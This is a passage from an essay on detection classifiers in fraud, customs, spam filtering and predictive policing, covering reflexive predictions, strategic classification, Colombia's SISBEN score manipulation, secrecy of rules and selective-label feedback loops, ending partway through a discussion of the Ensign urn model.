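# Detection models and the adversaries who adapt to them

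## Predictions that change what they predict

A classifier, or detector, is a statistical model that scores each case and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Banks use classifiers to find fraud in card payments, customs services use them to find contraband in freight, and intelligence agencies use them to find terrorists in communications records. The people a classifier targets notice what gets stopped and change what they do to avoid detection, so the next version is trained on records that their reactions and the model's earlier decisions have shaped. Statisticians, economists, game theorists and philosophers of social science have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

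### From payment to label

When someone pays 900 euros by card at an online electronics shop, the bank's system first turns the payment into features, which are recorded facts in numerical form, such as the amount and the payment terminal. The classifier then computes a score from these features. Banks usually use two thresholds to act on the score, as Deng (2026) describes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*. The system approves payments that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the higher one, and sends the rest to an analyst.

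Suppose this payment lands in the middle. The analyst calls the cardholder, who has never heard of the shop, and records the payment as fraud. That record is the label, the answer a model learns from. Engineers then add the payment to the examples they use to train the next model.

Very few payments get that phone call. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) assumes a small, fixed number of alerts a day, each of which triggers an investigation and so produces a label. For all other payments, the bank waits for a customer to complain. In one working system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the bank had blocked only 1 per cent of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30 per cent within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. *On some studies of Fraud Detection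 Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their card statements, so some frauds are never reported and stay in the data under the label "genuine".

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term "blind period" for the time between a decision and its label. Banks often try to compensate by checking whether incoming payments look different from last month's. This is of limited help because a competent fraudster's payments statistically resemble an honest customer's, so the share of fraud can rise while the features look the same.

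Deng proves a more direct version of the point. Suppose two worlds share every payment, score and matured label the bank has seen so far, but every payment the system is approving today is honest in one and fraudulent in the other. No calculation on the bank's records can distinguish them, so any guarantee about today's error rate must assume a limit on how far the present has drifted from the past. This holds even without an adversary, but an adversary makes the assumption much harder to defend.

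An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Out of a million payments in a day, 1,000 are fraudulent, so the base rate, the share of real targets in the population being screened, is 0.1 per cent. The classifier flags 1,500 payments, of which 600 are fraudulent. Its recall, the share of real targets that it flags, is 60 per cent. The other 900 flags are false positives, which are honest payments flagged by mistake. The false-positive rate, the share of honest payments that are flagged, is 900 out of 999,000, or about 0.09 per cent. Although that rate sounds excellent, three in five flags are wrong.

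The bank can count the 900 by investigating its own flags. To know its recall, it must also learn of the 400 frauds it missed. This is unusually easy with card fraud because most missed frauds have a victim with a bank statement and a reason to complain, whereas successful smuggling leaves nobody who will report it to customs.

### Merton's two prophecies

A prediction or measurement is reflexive when it changes the thing it is about. The best-known account of reflexivity is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton imagined a solvent bank, the Last National, and a rumour in 1932 that it was about to fail. Depositors who believed the rumour withdrew their money, and the withdrawals ruined the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false account of a situation that provokes behaviour that makes it true. He added that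 it sustains a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite events as proof of having been right all along. Other writers have rediscovered the idea under different names; *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among them.

A second case of Merton's comes closer to how a detector works. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, jobless after the First World War and barred from the unions, then took jobs with employers whose workers were on strike. The unionists took this as confirmation, although their decision to exclude Black workers, rather than a spreading rumour, had produced the facts that later justified it. Merton supported this account with evidence that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually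 disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted them. This became visible only after the unions changed their decision, and more observation under the old rule would not have revealed it.

Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", but gave it only a footnote. It is now more often called the self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that would have come true if nobody had made it. Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024), in *Reactivity in the human sciences*, give the example of an epidemic forecast that keeps the epidemic small by frightening people into staying at home. A fraud model defeats itself in much the same way when it learns to catch large electronics purchases and so causes thieves to switch to small ones.

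Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Philosophers have since disputed that limit. Marchionni and colleagues report Harriet Fagerberg's argument that knowledge of the Covid-19 virus led to restrictions, which altered which variants could spread and so changed the virus's genes. The virus did not have to be aware of anything for this to happen. The same can hold for fraud. If a bank stops every thief who opens with a large purchase, the thieves still in business will be those who open with a small one, whether or not any of them has worked out why.

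Unlike Merton's rumour, which was about the bank's future, a fraud verdict is about a payment already under way, and flagging an honest payment does not make it dishonest. But the detector can change next month's payments and the records used to judge this month's. Michelson (2022) draws this distinction in general form in *Reflexive Measurement*, defining a measurement as reflexive if it can causally affect either the phenomenon under study or the process that generates data about it. His example of the latter is a telephone survey that opens by announcing that it comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that deports people, and then asks whether the respondent is an undocumented immigrant. The survey does not change the number of undocumented immigrants, but the announcement makes the answers worthless.

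### Three routes back into the data

A detector can alter its own data in three ways: people respond to it, its decisions change outcomes, and its scores determine which cases anyone examines. This list condenses a finer classification by Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023). *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* describes automated decision-making as a chain of components, from the sampling of a person to the final decision, and identifies five components that the decision can feed back into.

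People's responses account for three of the five loops. A decision may change what a person is really like, only the person's observable features, or whether the person takes part at all. A thief who gives up card fraud is an example of the first, and a thief who splits one purchase into four is an example of the second. For the third, Pagan and colleagues cite speech-recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers, who then stop using them, so the models receive even less of their speech. Giving up fraud and disguising it both make the old pattern rarer, so a bank that sees fewer suspicious purchases cannot tell from that alone which has happened. Economists and computer scientists model such responses as people weighing the effort or expense of changing against the value of a better verdict.

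Decisions can also change the outcome before anyone records it. A lender who judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate makes default more likely, and a default is then recorded as evidence that the borrower was risky. Detectors more often prevent the outcome they predict. When a bank blocks a fraudulent payment, there is no loss, dispute or chargeback (the reversal of a payment after the cardholder contests it), so the bank loses its usual source of labels. Checking the prediction is harder when police arrest a suspect before an attack, because nobody can observe what the suspect would have done.

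The remaining route is through the model's effect on which cases enter its training data. Hiring algorithms learn only about the candidates whom the firm hired, lending algorithms only about people who received loans, and predictive policing algorithms only about crime in the neighbourhoods that police patrolled. Statisticians call such records selective labels. Pagan and colleagues note that this loop does not exist if a case enters the training data regardless of the decision about it. An operator can therefore break the loop by examining some cases that the model did not pick, without needing to understand the adversary. Operators have no comparable remedy for people's responses to predictions, which continue regardless of what the operator does with its records.

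*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) restates the same five loops and checks them against 27 papers, up from 24 in the earlier version. The list is complete only in the sense that it covers the examples in those papers, many of which concern fairness rather than crime. Pagan and colleagues found published examples of adversarial behaviour for just two of the loops, the ones in which people change themselves or their features. That probably reflects which literature they searched more than how smugglers behave, since smugglers can also move to a route that nobody screens. Their finding that feedback can reduce a bias, as well as perpetuate or reinforce one, deserves more weight, because it means that a loop does not necessarily make things worse.

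### Munk's claim and Munk's number

Munk (2017) is much less hopeful about feedback. In *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, a literature review in the internet-studies journal *First Monday*, Munk concludes that classification algorithms cannot predict terrorist attacks and that using them for this purpose is ineffective, risky and inappropriate. One reason Munk gives is that predictive analytics has "self-reinforcing, corrupting recursive effects", which Munk attributes to its lack of "an inner meta-model for its own learning- and pattern-dependent adaptation".

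The missing meta-model is most naturally read as a self-model, meaning an account, inside or beside the predictor, of how deploying the predictor changes behaviour and data. An ordinary classifier relates features to labels but doesn't represent how flagging people on those features will change who displays them and which cases later receive a label.

Munk claims that detectors without a self-model tend to reinforce and corrupt themselves, and that they do so because they lack one, which suggests that adding one would help. The first claim could be true without the second. Someone could accept the diagnosis but doubt the remedy, perhaps because they think no self-model could be accurate enough to be worth having, or that something simpler would work as well.

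Michelson states the diagnosis in its general form. He argues that where measurement is reflexive, we cannot know the social world without a model of the instrument's own causal effect. He considers statistical correction a stopgap at best, because subtracting a constant error assumes that the instrument errs in the same way each time, and encountering the instrument changes people. Plain retraining looks like a correction of this type. But Marchionni and colleagues describe an argument by María Jimenez-Buedo that an experimenter can remove an unwanted reaction by comparison with a control group, without a theory of why people react, provided both groups react to being studied in the same way. If detectors had something like a control group, the case for a self-model would be weaker than Michelson's argument implies.

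The number in Munk's title belongs to a different argument, about the ratio of false alarms to targets found. That ratio depends on the base rate *b*, the false-positive rate *f* and the recall *r*.

$$\text{false alarms per target found} = \frac{f\,(1-b)}{r\,b}$$

Put one terrorist in a population of ten million, let the detector wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent people, and grant it perfect recall. It flags about 100,000 innocent people along with the one terrorist. If recall is only 50 per cent, the expected figure is 200,000 for each terrorist found. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, make a similar calculation with a better machine: an algorithm with 99.9 per cent accuracy, applied to ten million people, still judges 10,000 of them wrongly. (Accuracy is a poor yardstick here in any case. A program that flagged nobody would be wrong about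 one person in ten million.)

This arithmetic doesn't involve adaptation. It would hold even if terrorists had never heard of the detector, and screening healthy people for a rare disease produces the same ratio. The usual remedies also apply, such as a more specific test or a second, independent check on everyone the first one flags. So the headline figure doesn't support the claim about missing self-models. A detector that avoided the base-rate problem, as many card-fraud systems roughly do, could still lack a self-model.

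The two problems are connected through the labels used to train the next model. Suppose investigators look into all 100,001 people on that list and wrongly confirm one innocent person in a thousand. They will return about 100 false "terrorist" labels along with the single true one, so the next model will learn to recognize terrorists mostly from examples of innocent people. Verhelst and colleagues describe a similar problem with US government watch lists. Known terrorists are too few and too unlike one another to train a model on, which makes it tempting to add names from the watch lists. But those lists contain large numbers of people wrongly labelled as threats, and a model trained on them would reproduce the error.

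### Stasis and corruption

Munk's "self-reinforcing" and "corrupting" point towards two different failures, and the evidence for them is different enough that they need separate names.

Stasis is the state in which a model keeps fitting the data it helps select while the real target moves elsewhere. Suppose customs officers open the parcels that a model flags, mostly from one port, and find contraband in some of them. Retraining on those finds makes the model weight that port more heavily. Meanwhile, most smugglers have moved to another port, where officers open almost nothing and so record almost nothing. Every figure the service can compute from its own inspections looks steady, and the labels are all correct, but they cover a shrinking share of the smuggling.

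Corruption is the gradual loss of meaning in features or labels because the people classified, or the people who report on them, react to the model. For example, an account that has been open for five years may once have been good evidence of an honest customer. Once thieves learn this, they buy old accounts, and account age no longer distinguishes them from honest customers. Labels can decay in the same way, for example if cardholders stop reporting small frauds because a report gets their card frozen for a week. If only the features have decayed, the operator will at least see performance fall, but once the labels decay, the operator can no longer measure performance reliably.

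The claim is that a detector with no model of its own effects tends towards one of these states. Testing it requires a comparison with the same detector given a self-model or some simpler safeguard, which should do better if the claim is right. Card fraud is a difficult case for the claim because the victims of missed fraud supply labels that the classifier did not select. A bank that retrains on their complaints can follow thieves to new methods, some days late, without modelling its own influence. Counter-terrorism and smuggling have no such supply of labels, so the claim is much more plausible there.

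## How people respond to being classified

A self-model would have to predict what people do once a detector starts flagging them. Most formal work assumes that people change their behavior when a more favorable result is worth more to them than what they give up by changing.

### The price of a better verdict

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turn this into a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts a person (+1) or rejects them (−1). Contestant stands for everyone the classifier will judge, and can change a person's features from *x* to *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). The best response is

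$$\Delta_f(x) = \underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\big[f(x') - c(x, x')\big]$$

Going from rejection to acceptance is a gain of 2, so a rejected person moves only if the cost of reaching some accepted point is less than 2, and then chooses the accepted point with the lowest cost. Jury's payoff is the share of people whose verdict after any move matches the truth about them before it. Jury commits first, knowing how Contestant will respond, which makes this a Stackelberg game. Later work has varied many parts of the model, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still presents it as the common formulation.

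Suppose a detector flags every score of 50 or more, a clear verdict is worth 10 units of effort to anyone, and lowering a score by one point takes 1 unit. Someone who scores 57 can get just below 50 with a little over 7 units, for a net gain of nearly 3. Someone who scores 63 would need more than 13 units to gain 10, so they stay put. Everyone between 50 and 60 therefore moves to just below 50, and the threshold of 50 now catches only the people whom a threshold of 60 would have caught before anyone reacted. An operator who expects this can set the threshold at 40 to begin with. Honest people move too, because a trader with nothing to hide who happens to score 57 gains as much from a clear verdict as a smuggler does.

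Changing a message to evade a filter can reduce a spammer's revenue even if the change itself is free. Hardt and colleagues accounted for this when they tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. They set the cost of each change to the revenue a spammer would lose from it, since a spam message is easy to write without its link but is then useless to the spammer. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the simulated spammers did only a little gaming, and even when the researchers deliberately gave it an inaccurate cost function. This is encouraging for the use of rough cost estimates, but the test did not measure how actual spammers would react.

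The efficient version of the method requires the cost of moving between two states to be the difference in their prices. If a school admits children partly on the number of books at home, for example, the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that, under this restriction, moving between any two states must be free in at least one direction. That fits books, which anyone can throw away, but a firm that shifts its freight to another port pays to switch and pays again to switch back. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard even if the operator knows everyone's costs exactly. In practice, this means that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for large problems.

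### Spam filters and an adversary

Eleven years earlier, in *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had modelled a more hostile contest, in which an adversary alters spam to get it past a filter while senders of legitimate email change nothing. The order of moves also differs. The designer first builds a filter on the assumption that nobody is tampering with the mail. The adversary then works out the best plan against that filter, and the designer responds with the best filter against that plan. Both sides know each other's costs and gains, and the adversary also knows the filter itself. The designer has the advantage of training messages from before any tampering began.

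The first filter adds up the evidence from each feature of a message and flags the message if the total reaches a threshold. The adversary looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them if getting through is worth the effort. For each innocent-looking message, the second filter calculates which spam messages the adversary would have changed into exactly that message, and includes their probabilities when estimating how likely the message is to be spam.

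Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary spam filter with an adversary-aware one on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With no adversary, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Against three simulated adversaries with different options and costs, it missed 481, 477 and 408, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93, 94 and 164. The adversary-aware filter also flagged at most one legitimate message as spam, compared with two for the ordinary filter, because the adversary hardly ever sends spam unaltered and a message that looks like unaltered spam is therefore probably legitimate.

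These numbers are close to the best that a self-model could achieve, because the second filter had a correct description of its adversary. They show how much such a description helps, but do not establish whether anyone fighting real spammers could get one. Dalvi and colleagues also explain that ordinary methods for data that drift over time are no substitute, because those methods do not let the drift depend on the classifier.

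When the contest ran for many rounds, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Features that the adversary used as cover in one round appeared in so much spam that the next filter treated them as suspicious. The adversary then dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again. This result depends on a simplification, because the simulated adversary kept treating every new filter as if it were the original, simpler kind.

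### How people learn the rule

Both models assume that people know the classifier that judges them. Sometimes that is realistic, because an authority publishes the rule or a regulator requires it to. More often people have to infer the rule from its verdicts. Each approval or refusal is a labelled example, and anyone who sees enough of them can fit a model, as the operator did. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) describes people who learn in this way from friends' experiences and from the media. It mentions a campaign in Germany that asked the public to donate their credit records so that it could reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring firm. The pooled records were close to a training set, although each donor knew little about the formula.

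Selection can change the mix of methods thieves use even if no thief learns anything. Suppose half of all thieves use method A and half use method B, and each month a detector permanently stops 60 per cent of the remaining A users and 10 per cent of the remaining B users. After three months, 6.4 per cent of the A users and 72.9 per cent of the B users are still active, so B's share has risen from 50 to 92 per cent. The bank's records would look much the same if thieves had studied the model and switched methods. But selection can only favour methods that somebody already uses, whereas a thief who understands the detector's rule can invent a new one. Keeping the rule secret may slow that thief down, but it doesn't affect selection.

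### Five responses that look alike

If customs officers at a port start using a detector trained on last year's seizures, and seizures halve within a few months, the fall could have several explanations. One is disguise, where the same smugglers send the same goods through the same port but change how the consignments look. Under displacement, the smuggling continues at another port, at another time or by another means that nobody screens. Exit means that people stop taking part in the activity under scrutiny, and it includes honest importers who give up the trade after repeated searches that find nothing. Under deterrence, would-be smugglers are as willing as ever but hold back while they think they would be caught. With real reform, the person or firm has changed and would no longer smuggle even if the detector broke down.

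Disguise leaves the harm where it was, displacement moves it somewhere else, deterrence lasts only as long as the threat, and exit may mean the country loses honest trade. Yet the port's own figures are the same in all five cases. Opening some unflagged containers at random would expose disguise, because the goods are still passing through the port, but telling displacement from deterrence requires measurements from places the detector does not cover.

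The strategic classification model represents only disguise. It compares the final verdict with the truth about a person's original features, so it assumes that changing those features can't change the truth. If a risky borrower pays off their debts, becomes a safe borrower and gets the loan, the model counts that as a mistake by Jury.

Whether a change is disguise or reform depends on whether it causes the outcome being predicted. Children from homes with many books do better at school, but a delivery of unread books will not improve anyone's grades. Researchers on causation write the rate of success among children who have the books as *P*(success | books), and the rate there would be if someone gave every child the books as *P*(success | do(books)). Where the two differ, people can game a classifier by acquiring the feature without acquiring what it stood for. Reform works through features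 that do cause the outcome. Training a classifier to predict does not separate the two kinds of feature, because either kind improves its accuracy as long as nobody is reacting to it.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) showed in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that anyone who designs a classifier to encourage reform must solve a causal inference problem. Records of people's features and outcomes are not generally enough to determine what would happen if people changed those features. Lenders can hope for reform because some of what they measure, such as debt, affects repayment. But the features that a fraud detector uses are mostly signs of fraud rather than causes of it. A thief who changes the size or hour of a purchase is still using a stolen card, so almost every easy response to such a detector will be disguise.

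### Colombia's poverty score

The best-documented response to a known threshold involves welfare benefits. In the 1990s, Colombia began to ration social programmes with a survey called the Census of the Poor, or SISBEN. Municipal staff interviewed families at home, and a formula turned their answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed about 18 million individual urban records from 1994 to 2003.

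Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the number of people at each score had shown no clear jump at the cutoff of 47. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

To find out how this had happened, Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most of them matched, so whoever was cheating had generally changed the answers rather than the scores themselves. They also looked for families in the same town and month whose answers were nearly identical, and found about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a representative survey from 1993, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality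 reported interviewing around 45,000 people in a single day, all of whom scored 31. Using what they call a "back of the envelope" calculation, Camacho and Conover estimated that roughly three million scores were altered, equal to about a third of the number of people who should have qualified.

They tested several innocent explanations. They counted all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump just under 47, so the formula did not favour those scores. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, gave smooth distributions when scored with the same formula, which counts against the idea that a recession in 1999 caused the jump by making more people poor. Towns had not turned to poorer neighbourhoods as the years went on, either. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, though only in the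 six months before a vote, which fits their view that local politicians were trading eligibility for support.

The study cannot fully separate the effect of releasing the formula from the effect of a change in public belief. In the early years, many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before elections. As people came to understand that qualifying depended on the score, demand for low scores would have grown even without a pamphlet. But a general wish for lower scores would not explain why the excess stops exactly at 47.

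The strategic classification model correctly predicts where scores clustered in this case. Officials could use the formula to work out which answers would bring a family under the line, which made cheating easier. But the model fits badly in another respect, because most of the cheating was probably done by officials with access to the data rather than by the families being classified. These officials could set a score precisely and with little effort or risk. A self-model for such a system would have to include the people who enter the data as well as the families they describe.

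### People who respond imperfectly

Hardt later co-wrote one of the most serious criticisms of his own model, *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021). It points out that if everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly, people must pile up on the good side of the threshold and leave a gap on the other, like the one between 50 and 60 in the example above. Making change harder for some people than for others doesn't remove the gap, because that affects only who moves, not where they go. Letting people respond slightly less than perfectly doesn't remove it either, so long as nobody makes a change that falls short of the threshold.

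Data often show no jump at a cutoff, even when people have a reason to get past it. Many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as their cutoff for the best loan rates, but in a set of scores from 2003 the distribution was smooth around 620. The review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and restaurants have a motive to post fake reviews, but the ratings show no significant jump at the rounding points. In a Kenyan field experiment, participants who could see the exact formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, but by widely varying amounts.

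The credit-score example is weaker than it looks because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders use different cutoffs and consider more than the score. New York's high-school exams are a more telling case, because scores there did bunch just above the pass marks. Teachers who graded their own schools' papers were raising students' scores so that they would pass. The bunching disappeared after the state reformed the grading, although students still knew the pass marks and wanted to pass. Colombia's officials, like those teachers, could set the scores themselves. Perfect response seems to describe such insiders, but it seems to describe poorly the people who have to earn, fake or guess their way to a score.

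Suppose that a random share of people, however small, never react to the detector and the rest react perfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with one feature, retraining would then change any threshold, and an operator who keeps retraining swings between a strict threshold and a lenient one. They also show that an operator who assumes everyone reacts perfectly will choose the strictest threshold justified under any of a broad class of plausible assumptions, so honest people go to more trouble than necessary to be cleared.

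In their alternative, which they call noisy response, each person reacts sensibly to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. In the example with a threshold of 50, a person who scores 55 and believes the threshold is 52 lowers their score by three points and is still flagged. Another person who scores 55 but believes the threshold is 47 lowers their score by eight points and is safe. Someone who scores 53 and believes the threshold is 54 does nothing and is flagged. Across many people, these errors smooth out both the pile-up and the gap, so there are again thresholds that retraining doesn't change. An operator can also estimate how hard it is for people to change their scores, and how large their errors are, before deployment. The model still assumes that people's guesses are right on average, which is doubtful when the operator is trying to mislead them.

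### What secrecy costs

Colombia's government brought in a second census in 2003, with a new questionnaire and a formula that it kept secret. That is the natural reaction, although Hardt and colleagues had doubts about it in general, writing that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from verdicts. Ghalme and colleagues ask what happens if an operator builds a classifier to withstand people who know the rule, then hides it, so that people respond to their own estimate of it, *f̂*. They define the price of opacity as the resulting increase in the operator's error rate:

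$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

An operator can misjudge a larger share of people when they respond to their estimate of its rule than when they respond to the actual rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues as the first to show this. An operator may therefore make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

A small error in what people believe about the rule can have a large effect, because everyone who moves goes to just below the threshold they believe in. Suppose the detector flags scores of 50 or higher, and people will lower their scores by up to 10 points to avoid being flagged. If everyone believes the threshold is 51, the believed rule differs from the real one only for scores between 50 and 51. But people who start between 51 and 60 move to just below 51, which is still too high, and those between 50 and 51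 stay where they are because they think they are safe. The detector therefore flags everyone who started between 50 and 60, all of whom would have been cleared under a published rule. If everyone had believed the threshold was 49, only those between 59 and 60 would have lost out, because they would have thought the move too large to be worthwhile.

In the setting that Ghalme and colleagues study, secrecy changes the verdict only for people who would pass under a published rule but fail under a secret one. Whether this raises or lowers the error rate depends on who they are. A well-designed lending rule is set on the assumption that creditworthy applicants will make the effort to meet it, so if the people affected are mostly creditworthy, secrecy turns them away and the error rate rises. In experiments on a large set of loan requests, the increase could be large, and the harm fell disproportionately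 on applicants with few social connections from whom to learn the rule. If the people affected are mostly smugglers, secrecy catches them and the error rate falls, which Ghalme and colleagues accept can happen. Their result is therefore a weaker argument for openness in crime detection than in lending, particularly where, as in the spam model, honest people don't adjust to the detector at all.

Secrecy has another drawback for an operator who wants a self-model. An operator who hides the rule has to guess what people believe it is, and those beliefs may be out of date. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who cannot see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. An operator who replaces a secret model every month may therefore face people who are still trying to avoid last year's models. In the paper's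 worst case, hiding the classifier can multiply the operator's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is higher the more slowly people forget old rules. If γ is 0.9, the operator can make ten times as many mistakes.

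## How a detector comes to see only what it already looks for

Offenders who change methods do the most damage when investigators examine only the cases that the model flags, because the operator then has labels only for those cases and trains the next model on them.

The problem of selective labels is older than machine learning. Doctors often order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill, so a study that counts only those patients can misjudge how well a cheaper test works. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this "verification bias" to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Lakkaraju and colleagues set out the machine-learning version in 2017, with bail as their main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court wants to know whether a defendant would miss the trial or commit another crime if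 released, but can never find out for those it keeps in jail.

### A thousand false claims a month

A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 fraudulent claims a month. In 800 of them (type A), the claimant has forged a receipt. In the other 200 (type B), the receipt is genuine, but the claimant still has the supposedly stolen goods. The insurer's model catches 90 per cent of type A and none of type B. Unlike in card fraud, there is no cardholder to complain, so the insurer learns of a fraud only by investigating a claim. Fraudsters whose claims fail try again the next month, and each month half of those still forging receipts switch to type B because it works better.

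| Month | Type A | Type B | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 720 | 72% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 360 | 36% |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 180 | 18% |

The insurer can see only the "Caught" column, where fraud has fallen by three quarters in two months. The total number of frauds hasn't changed, and the insurer now pays out on 820 of them instead of 280. But a manager might reasonably conclude that the model is scaring fraudsters off, because the insurer's records would look the same if type B had never existed and half of the forgers had given up each month.

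Other figures the insurer might check are no more helpful. Measured against known fraud, recall is 100 per cent every month, because every known fraud is one that the model flagged. Suppose the model also flags 480 honest claims a month. The share of flags that turn out to be fraud then drops from 60 per cent to 43 and then 27. The insurer would notice the drop, but the same thing would happen if fraud were disappearing. The natural response is to flag fewer claims and give the investigators other work, which leaves even fewer labels for the next model.

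### Why retraining does not find type B

Engineers who retrain the model must decide what to do with the claims nobody investigated. If they leave these claims out, the new training data contain no type B fraud, and the model can only get better at spotting forged receipts. Counting the claims as honest is simpler and provides far more data, but it mislabels 200 type B frauds in the first month, 600 in the second and 800 in the third. The model then learns to treat similar claims as honest.

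Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. For a claim with features *x*, training on investigated cases estimates the first of these two quantities, while the insurer needs the second:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid x, \text{investigated}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{fraud} \mid x)$$

A standard way to estimate fraud among all claims from the investigated ones is to weight each investigated claim by one over its probability of investigation. A claim that had a one-in-ten chance of investigation counts ten times, to represent itself and nine similar claims that nobody investigated. This works under two conditions, both of which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs for its exact estimates. Among claims with the same recorded features, fraud must be as common in the investigated ones as in the rest, and every kind of claim must have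 some chance of investigation. Type B claims have no chance of investigation, so there are no investigated cases to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the data include everything the original decision-makers knew.

A blind spot is rarely this complete. Some type B claims will resemble type A closely enough to get flagged, and investigators sometimes follow a hunch. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes use of such differences between people. If cases reach decision-makers more or less by chance, a case that one would ignore may go to another who examines it. An insurer that replaces twenty investigators with one model and one threshold loses this variety, probably without noticing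 that it was useful. It can restore some of it by investigating a few claims at random.

### Drug policing in Oakland

The best-known demonstration on actual police records is *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). They asked what would have happened if police in Oakland, California, had used PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program, to look for drug crime. PredPol divides a city into small squares and recommends the ones with the highest expected crime for extra patrols. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives its formula for the expected rate of crime in square *n* at time *t*:

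$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

The first term, μ, is the square's background rate. Each crime recorded there, at a time *t*ᵢ, adds a boost that fades as the days pass; θ sets its size and ω sets how fast it fades. The idea comes from earthquake research, where one tremor makes another nearby more likely. The formula doesn't account for how many hours police spent in the square, so ten recorded crimes count the same whether officers were there every day or once.

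Lum and Isaac ran this formula on Oakland's records of drug crime from around 2010. For a comparison that didn't rely on police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population of the city to estimate how many drug users lived in each 150-metre square. The estimated users were spread across Oakland, with more where more people lived. The recorded crimes clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, whose residents were mostly non-white and poor. The program would have sent patrols to much the same places, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents and other non-white groups at about one and a half times that rate.

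So far the program has only copied a bias in its data. To see whether using it would make that bias worse, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation, in which extra patrols had a 20 per cent chance each day of finding additional crimes in a targeted square. They added these crimes to the records. The predicted odds of crime in targeted squares, relative to the others, rose well above those in the first simulation, although nobody's drug use had changed.

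The Markup (2021) notes that the researchers ran the company's published algorithm themselves. No police force made these predictions or acted on them. The 20 per cent is also an assumption, so the second simulation shows the direction of the feedback but not how strong it would be in a real city. Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor map of drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. They also make the better point that the feedback result doesn't depend on the map. Even if the records had been representative at the start, patrols that followed the program would have skewed them.

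### An urn with two colours

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn. Each red ball in the urn represents a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball represents one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area it represents. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B, and if so adds another ball of the same colour. The officer has no prejudices and finds crime at its true rate, so any error in the result comes from the procedure.

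Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime rates. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution set by the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With 80 red and 20 black, perhaps because police used to patrol A more heavily, the share usually ends up between 72 and 88 per cent. Police could add thousands of records over years of further patrols and never learn from them that the areas have equal crime rates.

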